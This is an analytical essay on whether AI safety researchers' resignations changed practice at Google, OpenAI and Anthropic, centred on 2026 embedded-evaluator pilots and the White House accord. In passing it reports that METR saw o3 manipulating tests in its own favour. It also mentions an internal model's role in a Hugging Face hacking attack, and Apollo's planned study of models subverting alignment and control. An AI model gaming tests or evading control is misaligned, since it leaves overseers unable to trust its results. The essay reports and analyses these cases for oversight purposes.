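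The cases below are also the ones in which an effect is easiest to argue for, and they would exaggerate the influence of a typical departure. Safety staff leave these companies every few months, so any change in practice can be matched to an earlier departure. For most of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, no known change in practice addressed their concerns.

### Google's research review

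Google promised to change its research policies in February 2021, within three months of the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper. The timing and shared subject make a connection likely. But neither the promise nor the appointment of a new executive over her former team shows that reviewers stopped asking researchers to use a more positive tone.

By April 2025, however, Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, which suggests that the departures of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell did not make publication easier in the long run. The stricter rules do not prove that Google broke its promise, since they came four years later and had an obvious commercial motive. To measure the effect of the departures directly, Google would have to compare how often reviewers asked for softer wording in 2020 and 2022.

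### Anthropic and the spread of safety frameworks

The departure that created Anthropic appears to have had the largest effect. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI adopted the first version of its own framework on 18 December that year, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. OpenAI's framework limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk, and set up a staff group to advise on safety decisions.

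Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a disagreement about how carefully to build AI. At their own company, they could write their own safety rules, and publishing those rules let journalists and customers compare them with OpenAI's. This plausibly led OpenAI to work faster on its own rules.

But more than two years passed between the founders' departure and the first frameworks. In that time ChatGPT became famous and governments began to ask how AI companies managed dangerous models. OpenAI also employed people who wanted such rules for their own reasons. Nobody can say how much later OpenAI's framework would have appeared if the founders had stayed, and they might have written a similar one there.

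The law now also requires large developers to have written safety frameworks. OpenAI says it designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including those in California and the European Union. Large developers would need these documents even if Anthropic's founders had never resigned, so the documents' survival is poor evidence that the founders still have influence.

In February 2026 Anthropic itself dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Those commitments would have been the hardest part of its framework to keep, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. The usual defence for not pausing is that it would let a less careful company take the lead, but any company in a race can make that argument, including OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left.

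A company can also be stricter in practice than it promises to be. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) appeared on 4 December beside a summary of another report. According to that summary, Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data. Anthropic had also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use a newly trained frontier model. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down less than a year after giving up its promise to do so. But without the promise, outsiders have no rule for predicting the next delay or for objecting if there isn't one.

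### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, within weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI had just dissolved their team and was facing questions about whether it still took long-term risks seriously. Given the timing, the resignations likely affected when the board acted.

The committee could not supply the computing power Leike had asked for. OpenAI already had staff advising on safety decisions under its 2023 framework, so the committee added higher-level oversight to an existing process.

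The committee has lasted, however, and by late 2026 it had a practical role in work with outside evaluators. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, agreed to give the committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI asked it to remove from the public version. Transluce can also go to the committee with disagreements over access, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

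The committee's independence depends partly on who sits on the boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Those nine have a duty both to the charity's mission and to a business with investors. They can still delay a model, but an outside evaluator has reason to wonder how an appeal would end.

In the same month, OpenAI made a smaller change whose cause is much clearer. It dropped the harshest terms of its exit agreements within a week of a press report about them, after Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign.

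### The reactions to Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation drew a larger reaction than those of AI researchers who had previously resigned with warnings. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argued that earlier warnings had little effect beyond people who already followed the subject. By September 2026, he argued, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made a wider audience receptive.

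Publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted his thread. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked safety groups to spread the news, which is normal practice, but he did not think anyone had expected it to travel so far. He thought politicians were mostly joining in on an issue that was already growing.

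Lambert did not share Coxon's fears. He considered human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and expected people and limited resources to keep slowing the automation of AI research. He worried more about disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. But he believed Coxon was sincere and criticised people who had attacked him personally. Because he disagreed with Coxon's conclusions, Lambert had little reason to exaggerate the resignation's importance. In his account, its importance depended on the incidents that came before, so the same thread might have gone largely unnoticed a year earlier.

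The most concrete response came from Coxon's former employer. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to much of what its staff can see. On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do it too.

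Accounts of Altman's motive differ in emphasis. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) described the promise as a response to Anthropic's. NPR presented it as a response to safety concerns in general, and in a later report connected it with the details of the Hugging Face attack. Neither credited Coxon alone. The case for Coxon's influence rests on the order of events. Within four days, he resigned, Amodei answered him in public, and Altman matched Amodei's pledge.

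The Hugging Face incident would have been a good reason for the policy even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught what happened, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An outside evaluator who arrives shortly before a launch sees neither the training nor the company's own use of the model.

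### What OpenAI already allowed

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The assessors needed OpenAI's approval for what they published about pre-release tests.

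Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' models began to widen early in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. That July, Apollo Research assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

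By September, an agreement to let outsiders examine unreleased models would therefore not have been new. Altman's promise went further because an employee can search old discussions, ask a colleague why a test disappeared, and follow up with another team. Someone testing a model through a special account sees only what the company has chosen to provide.

### From the promise to the White House accord

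OpenAI started to define the work ten days after Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. The document covered four areas and seven principles. For example, assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases and check whether its staff had met the conditions in them. Ahmad wrote that assessors should be able to "challenge our assumptions". But companies would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

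Giving a company time to fix a problem before the finding is published is a normal safeguard. If an assessor finds a way around a model's protections, publishing it the same day would help attackers. Delay is harder to justify for findings that nobody can exploit, such as evidence that a team skipped a required test, because it then protects the company's reputation more than the public.

A second commitment followed on 29 September, when President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The accord sets out four kinds of checks on AI companies, among them independent oversight by a board and evaluation by outsiders. It also covers monitoring inside the company but creates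 no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

The signatories and the government interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu noted that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which allows both interpretations.

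Events on the same day show that OpenAI was under several pressures. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking started. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Attributing OpenAI's behaviour that autumn to a resignation would require explaining why these other pressures would not have been enough to cause it.

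The accord committed OpenAI to less than Altman had offered evaluators. Companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but they did not have to provide access like an employee's and could satisfy the accord with a much narrower arrangement.

Two days after the ceremony, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In their article on the dismissals, Turner, Scorah and Koch took the events as evidence that OpenAI could not police itself, since it had promised evaluators information and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. That fairly describes how the events looked from outside, but it assumes that the information was of the kind OpenAI had promised to share, which the company denies.

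OpenAI maintained its relationship with METR after the dismissals, although Balesni had feared the company would end it. METR was one of the four organisations that reached agreements with OpenAI in November.

### What the November agreements allow

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The assessors announced some of the terms themselves, so readers can compare those terms with the promise.

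Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team wants to know whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. It will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

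| Assessor | Work and access | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Access within an agreed scope; restrictions on talking to staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; METR sets its own priorities within that run | First phase covers only the selected run |
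| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and some internal tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study of model internals to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

METR will have substantial access. It will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. METR can then look for the point at which an unwanted behaviour appeared, which is impossible with the finished model alone. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a later assessment of the company's monitoring. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described an outside review of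 the monitoring. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after the review, although some changes were already in progress during Rein and Kaufman's work.

Goodfire's work is hard to call an independent assessment, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but he welcomed it because OpenAI would get more help with understanding its models. However useful that help is, a contractor doesn't help the public judge whether OpenAI is telling the truth, as an independent inspector would.

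### How far they fall short of the promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It has no financial reason to flatter OpenAI, because it is not taking payment for the pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. It does have a reason to keep the relationship friendly, since the two hope to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027. Its statement is therefore good evidence that the first agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise.

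The largest gap in the assessors' access is contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's Slack messages.

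An approved list has some merit. The dismissed researchers had asked for clear written rules on talking to outsiders, and employees on the list know that the company has agreed to the conversation. This might have prevented the kind of misunderstanding that Korbak describes. But an employee with bad news may not be on the list, and would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of the contact. This may especially deter the employees who have the most to tell an assessor.

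OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list. It also said no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges this. Letting outsiders read every internal message puts trade secrets and employees' privacy at real risk, so starting with a pilot makes sense. But Altman knew about those risks when he promised employee-like access, and he could have said so if he meant that OpenAI would work towards it over several years.

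The terms also cover what Apollo can tell the public. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the approval that OpenAI required in 2025.

A stricter rule applies to information from employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team dropped a test because a model kept failing it, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for records that establish the same fact, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no such records, Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, without disclosing the test.

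The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, since an engineer may know only part of the story. It also gives the company some control over the facts that are hardest to find in documents, which are often the ones an evaluator needs to talk to people to learn.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a different restriction prevents it from publishing results about such models. If it found hacking like that of the internal model in the Hugging Face breach, it could tell the board's safety committee but could not include the finding in its public report. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping details of unreleased technology secret, but the restriction covers results as well as technical details.

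Mowshowitz thought people should be both pleased and critical. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations and valuable subjects when nobody was forcing it to do anything. But the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating, and hoped the pilot would lead to something better.

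Based on the documents, OpenAI can plausibly say that it has done what it agreed to do under the accord. The accord gave the company a second commitment that was easier to meet than its earlier one, whether or not anyone intended this.

In the latest dispute over Apollo's access, EconoTimes reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The short article, on a minor financial news site, doesn't make clear whether OpenAI tightened the terms after the pilot began. Apollo had already described its access as limited in November, so it may have been objecting to the original scope.

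### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks closer to what both chief executives had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Some of these details come from a Ukrainian report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

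Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It said it could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a company can still withhold. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the subject of Coxon's warning. According to the post, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. This right was broader than the one described in October, so a separate agreement may have governed the work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

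Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is both a safety argument and a commercial one, because a description of how to automate AI research would be useful to every competitor. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. They are still better off than with only Anthropic's word, and METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. But giving evaluators closer access does not automatically give the public more to check.

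Coxon's departure may have affected practice more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Both companies promised similar access within days of his resignation. By early December, Anthropic had METR staff working with tools like those its own employees used, while OpenAI had smaller pilots with more restrictions. But METR had already worked with Anthropic on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, so Anthropic's programme started from a closer relationship.

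### Evidence of decline or no effect

Testing time did not visibly improve after the 2024 departures. By April 2025 some testers had only days with new OpenAI models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that month, than with an earlier model, o1. METR believed that more effort would have produced higher scores on some tests. It also observed o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

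The short testing period came almost a year after Leike resigned and the board created its safety committee, and neither had prevented it. Testers might have had even less time without them, but nothing published supports that. Competition between companies is enough to explain the hurry.

Shorter testing is not always worse, and METR wrote that tests before release are not "a sufficient risk management strategy" on their own. A company that spends less time testing a finished model but lets outsiders examine its training may catch more problems. The 2026 agreements could eventually compensate for some of the lost testing time, depending on how much of the training the assessors can see.

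Safety scorecards are a poor way to detect the effect of a departure, although their grades are easy to compare from year to year. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades partly on a survey that companies fill in, so a company may improve its grade by answering more fully. Each grade also combines many subjects. If a company published a better safety framework in the same year that it cut testing from weeks to days, its overall grade could rise while the practice its former staff had complained about got worse. Tracking a single measure, such as the number of days outside testers had with each model, would be more useful.

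In the table below, a strong effect means the change addressed the complaint soon after the departure and had few other likely causes. A moderate effect means the departure probably influenced the timing or content of a change that also had other causes. A weak effect means the departure may have influenced the change, but the evidence is mainly timing.

| Case | What changed | Other causes, or work already under way | Carried out? | Effect of the departure |
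|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google | New head for their team; promise to change research policies | Wider criticism of research review | Unclear; publication rules at Google DeepMind were stricter by 2025 | Weak |
| Anthropic's founders, OpenAI | A rival with its own safety framework; similar rules at OpenAI | Public concern; later, laws in California and the EU | Yes, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in 2026 | Moderate |
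| Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI | Safety committee of the board | Staff advisory group from 2023 | Yes; it had a role in the 2026 agreements | Moderate |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | End of the harshest exit terms | Press coverage and leaked documents | Largely | Strong |
| Coxon, Anthropic (comparison) | Employee-like access for METR at Anthropic | Hugging Face attack; earlier reviews by METR | Begun in October 2026, with heavy redactions in one published assessment | Moderate |
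| Coxon, on OpenAI | Altman's promise and four embedded pilots | Hugging Face attack; Anthropic's pledge; years of outside testing | Partly; access falls short of the promise | Weak to moderate |
| Coxon, on the White House accord | Voluntary commitment to outside evaluation | Months of incidents; pressure for regulation | Partly, and not legally binding | Weak |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Formal rules on assessors' contact with staff | Plans for outside assessment from September | Yes, though the rules restrict contact as well as permitting it | Weak |
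| OpenAI's 2024 leavers, on testing time | No known improvement by April 2025 | Competition; automated tests | No | None shown |
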